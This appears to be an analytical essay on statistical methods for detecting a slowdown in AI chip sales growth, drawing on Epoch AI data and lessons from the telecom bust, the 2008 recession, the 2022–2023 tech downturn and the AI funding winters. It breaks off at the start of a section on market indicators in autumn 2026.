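The analyst estimates the five coefficients by least squares and takes v as the cycle. The method forecasts each value from past data only, which is why *A Synthetic Business Cycle Approach to Counterfactual Analysis with Nonstationary Macroeconomic Data* (2025) prefers it for projecting a trend beyond the last observation.

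The regression gives no cycle value for the first 11 quarters, so a 12-quarter series leaves one observation for estimating five coefficients. With 16 quarters there are five observations, so the regression normally fits perfectly and every estimate of the cycle is zero. A 20-quarter series leaves nine observations, which is still far too few.

Hamilton notes that for most economic series, the simple change over two years gives nearly the same cycle as the regression. That version needs less data, but it does badly on AI chips. In Epoch AI's table of January 2026, quarterly sales of Nvidia and Google chips, measured in H100-equivalents, rose by 48% between the first and third quarters of 2025. Over the same period, their two-year growth fell from 18-fold to 8-fold, which would look like a collapse of more than half if read as a cycle. It fell because the comparison now started partway through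 the surge of 2023.

Moura (2022) makes this objection in general terms in a comment on Hamilton's *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*. Hamilton's trend lags behind the data by construction. His filter also introduces patterns of its own, and its two-year horizon is as arbitrary as the choice of λ in the Hodrick-Prescott filter.

Hodrick tested Hamilton's method and the HP filter on simulated series that resembled US GDP. Hamilton's method did better when the underlying process was simple, and the HP filter did better when trend growth changed slowly over time. He concluded that the choice depends on what the analyst already believes about the series. AI chip sales have had large changes in growth, which might favour the HP filter, but the filter needs ten years of data and the sales series is shorter than that.

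### Letting the growth rate drift

A state-space model describes how the hidden parts of the series change over time. Hodrick estimates a version that the economist Peter Clark proposed in 1987:

y(t) = g(t) + c(t)

g(t) = g(t−1) + d(t−1) + w(t)

d(t) = d(t−1) + u(t)

c(t) = φ₁c(t−1) + φ₂c(t−2) + v(t)

Here g is the trend, d is its growth rate and c is the cycle. The terms w, u and v are random shocks. A w shock permanently moves the trend's level, a u shock permanently changes its growth rate, and the effect of a v shock fades as the cycle returns to zero.

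The Kalman filter estimates the hidden trend, growth rate and cycle one quarter at a time. It predicts the next figure from its current estimates, then divides the prediction error among the three when the actual figure arrives. If shocks to the cycle are usually large and shocks to growth are rare, it assigns most of a bad quarter's shortfall to the cycle. For example, if sales come in 20% below the prediction and the filter assigns a tenth of each error to the growth rate, estimated quarterly growth falls by two percentage points. Several bad quarters in a row would lower it much further.

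This model suits AI data better than the other methods in some ways, because it can allow for known measurement error, cope with missing quarters and give a range for the current growth rate. But it is hard to estimate how large each kind of shock usually is. Even with 289 quarters of US GDP, Hodrick's estimate of how much the growth rate drifts was 0.021 with a standard error of 0.016, so it wasn't clearly different from zero. He also simulated 5,000 series of that length in which growth did drift, and a standard test wrongly rejected drift in every one. With 18 quarters of chip sales, an analyst would mostly have to assume the shock sizes instead of estimating them.

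### Searching for a break at an unknown date

Testing for a break is easy if an analyst knows in advance when it might have occurred, perhaps because an export ban took effect on a known date. The analyst fits one slope to the data before that date and another to the data after it, then checks whether the slopes differ by more than about two standard errors.

Usually the date is unknown, and an analyst who tries many dates and keeps the most impressive will often find a break by chance. The econometrician Donald Andrews published the standard solution in 1993. The analyst picks a candidate date τ and fits a line that can bend there:

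y(t) = a + b × t + δ × max(0, t − τ) + e(t)

A test statistic F(τ) measures how strongly the data support a change in slope δ at date τ. The analyst calculates it for every date except those in roughly the first and last 15% of the sample, and keeps the largest value. Because this value is the largest of many, it has to pass a higher threshold than a test at a single date chosen in advance. In the simplest case, the threshold is nearly 9 instead of 3.84, or about three standard errors instead of two. Trending series need different thresholds, but the same principle applies.

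Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998. Their method tries different ways of dividing the series into segments, fits a separate line to each, and keeps the dates that minimise the total squared error:

Σ over segments j of Σ[y(t) − aⱼ − bⱼ × t]²

Adding another break always reduces this total, so the analyst needs a further test or a penalty to decide when to stop. They also set a minimum length for each segment.

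These tests are least able to detect very recent breaks. In a series of 18 quarters, leaving out 15% at each end removes two or three quarters from each end, and the last quarters that remain still have very little data after them. It is also risky to extrapolate growth rates from a short final segment. Epoch AI used breakpoint fits to estimate that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. That may accurately describe recent months, but if it continued for a full year, spending would grow 4,096-fold.

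### Why 12 to 20 quarters can't identify a business cycle

Under a common definition, which Hodrick quotes, US business cycles last 6 to 32 quarters. Twenty quarters of data could contain three of the shortest cycles or less than two thirds of the longest. The AI chip sales series begins in 2022, and the most recent US recession that NBER has dated ended in April 2020, so the series contains no direct evidence of how a recession affects chip sales.

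A slow cycle can also look like a change in trend. Suppose chip sales had a smooth four-year cycle that took them from a third above trend to a quarter below it. When the cycle was falling fastest, sales would grow at only half the trend rate. An analyst with a year of data from that period would see a real slowdown but couldn't tell whether it would last.

These are rough minimum lengths for quarterly data:

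| Method | What it estimates | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | One constant growth rate | 2 to 3 years |
| HP filter | A smoothly changing trend | About 5 years on each side of the date of interest |
| Hamilton's regression | Error in a two-year forecast | 12 quarters for one value, 10 years or more for reliable ones |
| State-space model | Trend, changing growth rate and cycle | Several complete cycles |
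| Andrews test | One break at an unknown date | About 10 years |
| Bai-Perron method | Several breaks | Longer still, depending on the number of breaks |

### Borrowing information from elsewhere

The AI data cover too short a period to estimate φ₁ and φ₂, which describe how a slump deepens and fades, but an analyst can estimate them from a longer series. US national accounts include quarterly equipment investment back to 1947, and monthly figures for worldwide semiconductor sales go back to the 1980s. With estimates from one of these series, the analyst needs the AI data only to estimate the trend.

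This assumes that AI chip sales behave like earlier chip sales, which is debatable. Older chip cycles involved many buyers of computers and phones, while a handful of companies buy most AI chips and often sign contracts years ahead. AI chips are also now a large part of the semiconductor total, so the latest years of that series aren't independent evidence. Using the older cycle is still better than using none, as long as the analyst checks whether the conclusion changes with a longer or deeper cycle.

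Another option is to add variables that might explain the cycle:

growth(t) = α + β × interest rate(t−k) + γ × cash flow(t−k) + e(t)

where k is a delay of a few quarters. If higher borrowing costs fully explain a slowdown, it should end when borrowing gets cheaper. With so few data points, though, the regression can easily go wrong. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in mid-2023, just as AI chip sales took off. A simple regression on those years would suggest that higher interest rates cause companies to buy more chips.

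The relationship between borrowing costs and capital spending can also change. Borrowing costs mattered less to hyperscalers when they could pay for their data centres out of current earnings. Alphabet's free cash flow has since turned negative, as Rijo reported, so the company needs savings or outside finance for part of its capital spending. Its spending is therefore probably more sensitive to credit than the data from 2022 to 2025 suggest.

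Analysts can also split growth into quantity, price and efficiency. Computing power sold is the number of chips multiplied by the power of each, and spending is the number of chips multiplied by the price of each. According to Epoch AI's January table, the computing power of Nvidia's sales grew 2.85-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. The number of chips fell by 3%:

2.85 = 0.97 (chips) × 2.94 (power per chip)

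1.71 (spending) = 0.97 (chips) × 1.77 (price per chip)

More powerful chips accounted for all of the growth in computing power, partly because sales of the weak H20 nearly disappeared after export rules changed. Excluding the H20, the number of chips rose by 28% and the average computing power per chip rose 2.3-fold. The table uses one fixed price for each model, so it can't show whether Nvidia gave larger discounts.

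Separating computing power per chip from the number of chips sold helps to explain a slowdown. If computing power per chip stops rising while buyers purchase as many chips as before, the likely cause is a gap between chip generations. If buyers purchase fewer chips and prices fall, weaker demand is the more likely cause.

### An illustrative detection example

An invented example can illustrate how long it would take to detect a real slowdown. Chip sales have been growing 2.5× a year, or 0.229 log points a quarter. Growth then falls to half that log rate, 0.115 a quarter, or about 1.6× a year. Each quarterly figure has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.15. An analyst knows the old growth rate exactly and fits a new straight line to the quarters since the change.

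After four quarters, the distances from the average date are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their squares add up to 5. The standard error of the new slope is 0.15 / √5 = 0.067, so the change in slope of 0.1145 is 1.7 standard errors. After five quarters, the squares add up to 10 and the change is 2.4 standard errors.

| Quarters since the change | Standard error of new slope | Change in standard errors | Chance of passing a threshold of 1.96 |
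|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.067 | 1.7 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.047 | 2.4 | 67% |
| 6 | 0.036 | 3.2 | 89% |
| 8 | 0.023 | 4.9 | Over 99% |

Even if growth halved, it would therefore take more than a year to detect the change with any confidence. By the end of the fifth quarter, expected sales would be 44% below the old trend. If the analyst didn't know when the change happened and used a threshold of three standard errors, six quarters of data would give only slightly better than even odds of detecting it. Chipmakers also take a month or two to publish each quarter's results.

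If the analyst trusts the level of the old trend line as well as its slope, a faster test is to measure the growing gap between that line and actual sales. The expected change is 2.9 standard errors after three quarters and 4.2 after four. But a single lost quarter followed by normal growth would also trigger this test, so it is better for detecting a problem than for showing that growth has slowed for good.

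The noise level matters a great deal. Epoch AI's quarterly totals were typically only about 0.07 log points from a straight line between the start of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. This understates the noise in the underlying sales, because Epoch AI smooths the series by spreading fiscal-quarter figures evenly over calendar months. Four quarters would be plenty only if the true noise were that low. Epoch AI's usual 90% interval, a factor of 1.5 in either direction, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.25 log points for a single chip model in a single quarter. Some of that error is the same every quarter and doesn't affect growth, so 0.15 log points is a reasonable compromise.

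Errors also tend to persist. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025) applied Hamilton's regression to 189 US economic series and found that about 85% to 89% of a typical error carries over to the next quarter. Four weak quarters in a row may therefore all reflect the same temporary problem.

### Epoch AI's two growth estimates

On 9 January 2026, Epoch AI reported that global computing capacity from AI chips had been growing 3.3× a year since 2022. On 29 October it reported growth of about 2.5× a year since 2024, after roughly 6× in 2023. The two growth rates cover different periods, so the difference between them does not by itself show that growth slowed sharply during 2026.

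The January and October estimates both describe computing power sold each quarter, which is a flow, so the difference between stocks and flows can't explain the gap between them. The October headline matches this, but the January headline misleadingly refers to total available capacity, which is a stock. Epoch AI explains that it produced the January estimate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales of computing power.

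The main difference is the starting date. These are quarterly totals from the January table:

| Quarter | Computing power sold (thousand H100-equivalents) | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | 534 | +36% |
| Q1 2024 | 925 | +73% |
| Q2 2024 | 1,119 | +21% |
| Q3 2024 | 1,361 | +22% |
| Q4 2024 | 1,903 | +40% |
| Q1 2025 | 2,718 | +43% |
| Q2 2025 | 3,047 | +12% |
| Q3 2025 | 3,892 | +28% |
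| Q4 2025 (incomplete) | 1,547 | −60% |

In the January data, a straight-line fit to the seven complete quarters from the start of 2024 gives growth of 2.7× a year, so most of the slowdown in the October headline was already present. On a logarithmic scale, moving the starting date from 2022 to 2024 accounts for about 70% of the drop from 3.3× to 2.5×. Newer quarters and revised data account for the rest.

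A single growth rate calculated from 2022 onward doesn't describe any part of the period very well, because growth sped up sharply after that year. Nvidia's sales of AI computing power barely grew between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, from 71,000 to 77,000 H100-equivalents. The total for Nvidia and Google then rose almost sixfold over the following year.

### Breaks that come from the data

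The 73% jump in the first quarter of 2024 is largely due to the table adding Amazon, AMD and Huawei that quarter. Nvidia and Google alone grew by 30%. Epoch AI says the missing makers accounted for less than 10% of production at that point and probably had little effect on the growth rate, but they make up 25% of the quarter's computing power in its own table. Including them does affect the growth rate, since a straight-line fit from 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 gives 3.9× a year with all makers and 3.5× with only Nvidia and Google.

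The 60% fall at the end of the table isn't real either. The Nvidia and Google figures for that quarter stop around the end of October, and AMD's are missing. Epoch AI marks the Nvidia and Google rows as incomplete, but a reader who misses those labels could report the fall as the largest on record for AI chips.

The incomplete quarter may have affected the January estimate. Including it lowers the fitted growth rate since 2022 from 3.9× to 3.4× and widens the 90% interval to roughly 2.9× to 4.0×. These figures are close to the published estimate of 3.3×, with an interval of 2.7× to 4.1×, but Epoch AI doesn't say which quarters it used and has since revised the data.

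In one of those revisions, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the total computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only about 5%. It had concluded that Google switched to newer TPU models faster than previously estimated. A revision like this can change the estimated growth rate because it affects some quarters more than others.

Mixing versions of a dataset is particularly risky. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice in its figures on chip owners, which inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. If buyers received 5 million H100-equivalents in the next quarter, an analyst who subtracted the uncorrected total from the next quarter's corrected one would get only 4 million. The 5% error in the stock would become a 20% error in the flow, almost as large as a normal quarter's growth.

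Other indicators may have had similar false alarms. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often open research papers mention particular AI chips. Last year the publisher asked whether 2025 was the first real slowdown after six years of growth. It now projects that mentions will rise 10.7% in 2026, to just above the 2024 peak, and calls 2025 "a pause, not a rollover". That may be right, but the projection uses counts only up to 1 June, so the new verdict also depends on an incomplete year.

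### Three explanations for the slower growth

Growth in new computing power slowed from roughly 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5× since, a drop too large for revisions or changes in coverage to explain. It could be a structural break in the growth rate, but that would mean treating 6× as an established trend, and that rate lasted only about a year.

A one-off surge explains the data better. Epoch AI links the growth of 2023 to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100 chip. In its January table, the H100 and H200 account for 88% of the increase in quarterly computing power from the end of 2022 to the end of 2023. By the end of 2023, sales were about 2.4 times what they would have been with growth of 2.5×, and they didn't fall back afterwards. This looks like a lasting rise in the trend's level, which is a kind of structural break. But the end of the surge doesn't mean that AI's long-run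 growth has weakened.

A longer series supports this reading by giving some evidence that growth of 2.5× a year was normal before 2023 as well as after it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or about 2.5× a year. It measures the largest individual systems, not total chip sales, so the match with sales growth could be partly a coincidence.

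Epoch AI found signs that growth has slowed again since 2024. They were not statistically significant, but that is only weak evidence against a slowdown. With about ten quarters of data and noise of 0.15, a halving of the growth rate midway through would be expected to show up as a change of only 1.7 standard errors.

A lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips is a plausible explanation, because growth has been just as uneven before. Computing power sold rose by 12% in the second quarter of 2025, the same quarterly rate as the slowdown in the detection example, and then by 28% in the next quarter. Growth was also slower in the two quarters before Blackwell sales began, at 21% and 22%, and then reached 40% and 43%.

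Rubin sales should help show whether the slowdown is a lull or a change in trend. After a lull, growth should exceed 2.5× a year for a while and bring sales back to the old trend line. If the trend has slowed, the new chips may still produce a strong quarter or two, but sales will stay below that line. Analysts will also have to look at Nvidia separately from Google. At 2.5× a year, total sales would have been close to 10 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The jump in TPU shipments that quarter added about 1 million, or roughly 10%, which is almost enough to hide a halving of growth for one quarter.

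## What past downturns did to technology investment and research

The AI chip data contain no deep slump, so evidence of how one affects investment and research has to come from earlier downturns. Four are useful, and they differ greatly in severity.

| Episode | Sharp fall close to the new technology | Worldwide chip sales | US business R&D | What kept growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom bust, 2000–2003 | North American carriers' capex, about 60% | −32%, back at peak in 2004 | −4%, back at peak in 2004 | Internet traffic |
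| Recession, 2008–2009 | Google's capex, 66% | −11%, back at peak in 2010 | −4%, back at peak in 2011 | Google's revenue and research |
| Technology downturn, 2022–2023 | US venture investment, about 50% | −8%, back at peak in 2024 | No fall | Frontier training compute |
| AI funding collapses, 1970s and late 1980s | Public grants for AI, with no consistent series | – | – | Power of ordinary computers |

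The chip figures come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, and those for research and development (R&D) come from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Both are yearly totals in dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Yearly totals hide short slumps, such as the one between the third quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009, when chip sales fell by about a third.

### The telecom bust and internet traffic

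In the late 1990s, American telephone and data carriers raced to build fibre-optic networks. The industry's fixed investment rose from $53 billion in 1993 to $70.7 billion in 1996, then more than doubled over the next four years (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2006). Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, stress that new technology and new regulation arrived together, which made market forecasts very uncertain and, as it turned out, very inaccurate.

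Carriers' capital spending peaked in 2000. Lightwave's *Carriers' capital expenditures seen bottoming out by year's end* (2003) reports that the research firm iSuppli expected it to fall 60% from that peak, or $62 billion, by the end of 2003, which implies a drop from about $103 billion to $41 billion. The Economic Policy Institute puts the fall at about 50% for local carriers alone. Worldwide, capital spending fell from about 31% of carriers' service revenue in 2000 to 20% in 2003, according to Lightwave's *Service-provider capex budgets improving*. If revenue was flat, that would be a smaller fall of about 35%.

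Carriers were late to cut capital spending because they had signed two- to three-year contracts to complete their networks. Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures* puts the revenue peak in 1998 (presumably the peak in revenue growth), two years before capital spending peaked.

Forecasters expected the slump to end sooner than it did. In December 2001 the research firm RHK predicted that North American wireline carriers would cut capital spending by 20% in 2002 and then start to recover, reaching about $80 billion by 2005, according to Compound Semiconductor's *RHK Sees Rebound In North American Service Provider Capital Expenditures In 2003* (2001). North American carriers' spending fell by 22% in 2003 and was heading for a further 2% fall in 2004, according to another firm's figures cited in Duffy's *Stable spending* (2004). Two decades later, American carriers still hadn't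 regained their 2000 spending in dollars, according to figures from the trade association USTelecom. Jobs fell more slowly than capital spending, by 25.3% from March 2001 through 2005, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cutting the cord*.

Internet traffic growth did not slow during the crash. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, estimates that traffic on US internet backbones, the main long-distance links, rose from 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 to 80,000–140,000 at the end of 2002. The ranges are wide, but they imply about fourfold growth in two years, the same annual doubling as before the crash. His *Internet Traffic Growth* found that traffic was still growing at close to that rate afterwards.

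Network builders had expected demand to grow much faster than it did. In September 2000 an executive at UUNET, a large internet carrier, claimed that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, which is 16-fold growth a year. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, carriers increased their miles of long-distance fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold while demand grew about fourfold. Coffman and Odlyzko conclude in *Growth of the Internet* (2001) that the crash came when investors noticed this gap.

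Demand grew only fourfold even though internet traffic doubled every year, because the internet was a small part of what the networks carried. Odlyzko's figures for 1997 show how this works if each growth rate stays constant:

| Use | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size four years later (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and other data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
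| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | – | 399 |

Anyone who applied the internet's true growth rate to the whole network would have wrongly expected 16-fold growth. An analyst could make the same mistake with AI by assuming that demand for all AI chips grows as fast as frontier training compute, which grows about 5× a year.

A downturn in spending is therefore poor evidence that people are using a technology less. Growing use is also poor evidence that spending will hold up, since healthy growth in traffic didn't save the carriers.

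### The recession of 2008–2009

The 2007–2009 recession started in housing and banking, and it hurt technology companies mostly because customers spent less and credit was harder to get. Chip sales and business R&D passed their earlier peaks within about three years.

Google is a useful example because it was already a large builder of data centres and had little need to borrow. It cut capital spending from about $2.4 billion in 2008 to $0.8 billion in 2009, then spent $4 billion in 2010. In 2009 its revenue grew by 9% and its R&D spending rose slightly, from $2.79 billion to $2.84 billion. An outsider who judged Google's research by its capital spending would have wrongly concluded that research fell sharply in 2009 and grew fivefold in 2010.

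Google could do this partly because its researchers didn't need many new servers. A frontier developer today uses far more computing power for research, so a two-thirds cut in new chips would be harder to absorb, though it would keep the chips it already owned.

### The technology downturn of 2022–2023

Interest rates rose quickly in 2022. Technology shares fell and companies cut jobs, including in some safety teams, though the US economy avoided a recession. If total AI investment were a good guide to frontier activity, frontier training should have slowed too.

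Worldwide corporate investment in AI fell by about a fifth in 2023, to $189 billion, according to Stanford HAI's 2024 survey. That total includes mergers and purchases of minority stakes, which tend to shrink when share prices fall. Private investment in AI companies fell by only 7%, to $96 billion. Within that, investment in generative AI, which includes the frontier developers, grew about eightfold to $25 billion.

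Hyperscaler spending stalled as well. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $151 billion in cash on property and equipment in 2022 and $147 billion in 2023. But Amazon spent $11 billion less, mainly because it cut spending on warehouses and transport, while the other three together spent 8% more. In 2024 the four spent nearly $230 billion.

Compute used for frontier training grew quickly throughout. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) used about 2 × 10²⁵ and Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023) about 5 × 10²⁵. That is 20-fold growth in 20 months, or about 6× a year, slightly faster than the long-run trend.

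Some of this growth reflects earlier decisions. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before many of the job cuts. Gemini Ultra and Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI are better evidence. Google trained Gemini Ultra during the downturn, and Microsoft announced its investment, which news reports put at $10 billion, within a week of announcing 10,000 job cuts in January 2023.

The test is therefore clear evidence against using the totals as a proxy for frontier activity, at least in a mild downturn. In 2022 these companies could easily protect frontier training because it was a tiny part of their budgets. A single training run cost tens of millions of dollars, while the four companies' combined capex was $151 billion. Protecting frontier training would be harder now that AI is the main reason for their capital spending.

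### Two collapses in AI research funding

Funding for AI research has collapsed twice, in periods that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* calls AI winters, the usual term. Statistical offices did not count AI research separately then, so nobody can calculate a peak-to-trough fall as they can for telecom capex, and the record consists mainly of programmes that ended.

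In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged machine translation slower and less accurate than human translation, and American agencies withdrew most of their support. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical review for the UK's Science Research Council, which then limited AI research to a few universities. The US military research agency DARPA ended a speech-recognition programme of about $3 million a year in the mid-1970s. Large-scale support returned in 1983, about a decade after Lighthill's review, when the UK started its Alvey programme and DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing programme.

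The second collapse started in 1987. Companies had been buying expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, along with special computers to run them. Ordinary workstations became fast enough to do the same work for less, which destroyed a market worth roughly half a billion dollars. DARPA's new head of computing research cut AI funding around the same time. It's hard to say when funding recovered, because many researchers continued similar work under other names.

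The US economy was growing from 1987 to 1990, so a recession can't explain the second collapse. Disappointing results explain both collapses better than the economic cycle does. The influential paper on training neural networks by backpropagation appeared in 1986, and work on neural networks spread even as expert systems declined. Computers also kept getting faster, which later made neural networks practical.

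### Why recessions should encourage research

Economists have a good argument that firms should do more research in a recession. Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, links it to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought downturns could help long-run growth. The model in Barlevy (2004), in *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models*, makes it precise. A workforce of size L has R people in research and L − R in production. With the stock of capital fixed at 1, output is:

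Y = z × [A × (L − R)]^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology, α is capital's share of output, and z is high in booms and low in recessions. Moving one more worker into research reduces current output by:

(1 − α) × Y / (L − R)

With the same number of people in research, a 5% fall in z reduces the output lost by not having them in production by 5%. The expected number of discoveries, φR, doesn't depend on z, which matches evidence that researchers produce about as many patents for a given effort in recessions as in booms. Since society gives up less output for each discovery in a recession, the best plan for society is to shift people into research then and back into production when demand returns.

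The argument holds only if workers can switch between the two jobs. Research scientists mostly can't, but about 40% of US firms' R&D wages go to support staff, who could switch more easily.

### Why firms usually do less

R&D tends to fall in recessions. Barlevy compared NSF data on R&D spending and research staff with US recessions from 1954 to 2002. At least one of the two fell in almost every recession year, except in the early 1980s, when both kept growing at about their earlier rates. Ouyang (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of R&D*, found the same tendency in data for individual industries.

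R&D spending fell much less than capital spending. In the two slumps at the top of this section, US business R&D fell by about 4%, while telecom capex fell by half or more. Much of R&D spending is salaries, and a firm that dismisses experienced researchers loses knowledge it can't easily replace. The worst-hit companies still cut R&D far more than the average. Lucent, which made telecom equipment and owned Bell Labs, cut it from about $3.5 billion in its 2001 financial year to $1.5 billion in 2003.

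The obvious explanation for firms cutting R&D in recessions is a shortage of credit. Firms have less cash, and lenders are reluctant to finance work that leaves nothing to repossess if it fails. Berman, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment evidence from France*, tested this on 13,000 French firms between 1994 and 2004, using missed payments to suppliers and lenders as a sign of trouble getting credit. Firms with good access to credit raised R&D in bad times, as the theory predicts. In more constrained firms, R&D dropped sharply in recessions and didn't rise by as much in upturns, so several cycles would leave them with less research overall.

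The reversal appeared only in industries that depend heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as security.

Barlevy's results for the United States are different. He looked separately at listed firms with at least $50 million in cash and at those with a net worth of at least $150 million, both in 1996 dollars. Their R&D growth followed the economy more closely than the average firm's and fell in every recession, including those of the early 1980s. If limited access to credit were the only reason R&D falls in recessions, these firms would have increased theirs.

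The two studies can both be right. An early version of the French paper measured R&D as a share of all investment, and that share can rise while R&D itself falls if the firm cuts spending on machines by a larger percentage. Cash is also an imperfect sign of easy credit, because firms that expect trouble borrowing have a reason to hoard it. Credit explains part of the pattern but probably not all of it.

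Barlevy (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, gives another reason firms do less research in slumps. A firm profits from a discovery only until rivals build on it, so profits in the first year or two matter most. Suppose a discovery costs $20 million to make in a boom and $18 million in a slump, and earns $15 million a year in good times and $9 million in bad times. If rivals catch up after two years, the firm gains $10 million by making the discovery in a boom and nothing by making it in a slump. If the firm could keep the profits for ten years, half good and half bad, it would earn $120 million whenever it started, so it would do better to start in the slump, when the discovery costs $2 million less.

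In the simplest form of Barlevy's model, profits don't vary enough to stop research from rising in recessions. Research falls only after Barlevy adds fixed costs, which make profits swing more. But the explanation makes a testable prediction, and Sedgley, Burger and Tan report a finding consistent with it. Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014) found that R&D follows the cycle more closely in industries where products become obsolete quickly and patents protect them poorly.

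That description fits frontier AI, where a leading model may keep its lead for only a few months. But the theory treats research as labour, while AI developers' main cost is the computing power needed to train models. If customers used AI less in a slump, a developer with fixed computing contracts could run experiments on the idle chips at almost no extra cost. This applies the old argument for research in recessions to chips instead of workers, and it holds only while the developer can still pay for the chips.

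### Venture-funded research

Venture investors, who buy stakes in young companies, cut back much more in downturns than established firms do. American venture investment fell by about 80% between 2000 and 2003, by roughly 30% in 2009, and by half between 2021 and 2023.

Howell, Lerner, Nanda and Townsend (2020) used four decades of American patents to examine whether recessions affect innovation. Funding fell most for the youngest companies in recessions. Patents from venture-backed firms during recessions were cited less by later patents, were less original and had weaker links to basic science. This counts against the popular idea that recessions remove weak projects and leave the best ones.

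Citations are only a rough measure of a patent's influence, and many good software ideas are never patented. Still, an earlier study by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) supports the same conclusion. Start-ups that got their early funding in hot markets failed more often, but those that went public were worth more and had more influential patents. Plentiful money seems to let investors take risks on unusual ideas.

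These studies describe small companies looking for early funding. Anthropic and OpenAI can each raise tens of billions of dollars, so the results probably apply better to newcomers who hope to compete with them.

### Is the AI boom bigger than the dot-com boom?

How large the AI investment boom is relative to the 1990s boom depends on the definition used, and many comparisons mix two definitions. A Barron's article carried by Mint in October 2026 uses the same kind of measure for both periods. It reports that US capital spending on AI-related goods and services had risen by about 1.2% of GDP since the start of 2020, compared with a rise of about 1.5% of GDP over the same length of time in the 1990s. On this measure, the present boom is about four fifths as large as the earlier one.

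Both figures are changes in a share of GDP rather than the share itself. The 1.2% is also a high estimate for AI, because the starting date is nearly three years before ChatGPT and companies bought many ordinary computers during the pandemic. But the article came out just before the strong third-quarter figures, so the gap has probably narrowed since.

Measured by the builders' capex as a share of US GDP, the present boom looks about twice as large as the dot-com boom, which is the opposite of what the national accounts show. The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, or a little over 2% of GDP. North American carriers spent about $103 billion in 2000 on iSuppli's figures, or about 1%. But the hyperscalers' figure includes spending outside the US and on warehouses and robots, while the carriers' figure leaves out the computers and software that other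 companies bought in the 1990s. That wider spending was a large part of the dot-com boom, so the national-accounts comparison is better for the economy as a whole. The capex comparison is more relevant to the risk of a few companies overbuilding.

### How far the old episodes apply

Telecom carriers in 2000 relied on debt, and hundreds of companies went bankrupt. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that their debt grew by nearly $1 trillion, about a tenth of US GDP at the time. The same share of GDP today would be over $3 trillion. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI-related debt was growing by about $100 billion a quarter in late 2025. At that pace, it would take nearly eight years to reach the equivalent amount, though borrowing could speed up.

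The largest AI builders have mostly funded their spending from earnings, as Google did in 2009, so the telecom bust is a closer match for neoclouds than for Microsoft. But that difference is shrinking. By June 2025, capex at Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had reached a record 60% of the cash their businesses generated, and Alphabet has since spent more cash in one quarter than it generated. Odlyzko told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that he was concerned about the growing use of complex financing, which he considers typical of bubbles. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* compares chipmakers' investments in their own customers with the loans telecom companies made so that customers could buy equipment.

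Buyers are also more concentrated now. The four largest hyperscalers account for about three quarters of the largest builders' planned 2026 spending. With so few buyers, one company's decision to cut back can sharply reduce the total, but a company with ample cash can restore its spending just as fast. Google's spending was back above its old level within a year. AI research in the 1970s depended on an even smaller group of funders, and a few officials were able to end whole programmes. Private companies now pay for most frontier work, so government grant cuts alone couldn't cause the same kind of collapse, but investors losing faith in the technology could.

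The carriers' surplus fibre lasted for decades. Newcomers bought it cheaply, and carriers had little reason to lay more. Surplus AI chips would lose value much faster, because new ones offer far more computing per dollar. Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology-policy specialist at Princeton, argues that cheap three-year-old chips wouldn't help newcomers much against companies that can afford the latest ones. A glut of chips should also end sooner, so chip purchases could recover faster than telecom capital spending did. Buildings and power connections are more like fibre because they last much longer than chips.

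Telecom carriers built far more capacity than anyone used, whereas Amazon says customers use its new AI capacity almost as fast as the company can install it. This difference is the best reason to doubt that the downturn of 2000 is about to repeat. But some of the biggest customers are AI developers who pay partly with investors' money, and they would need less computing if that funding shrank.

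## Diagnosing a downturn while it is under way: autumn 2026

AI shares have fallen steeply since October 2026, yet Nvidia has just reported a record quarter, and the rating agency Moody's expects the largest builders of data centres to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. These facts are compatible because share prices can fall within minutes of bad news, while a very large data centre takes about two years to build. An analyst in early December therefore has to work out which figures could already have changed if a downturn had begun.

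### The order in which indicators should move

If investors lose confidence in AI, share prices should fall first, and credit spreads should widen soon after. A *credit spread* is the extra interest a borrower pays above the rate on a government bond of the same maturity.

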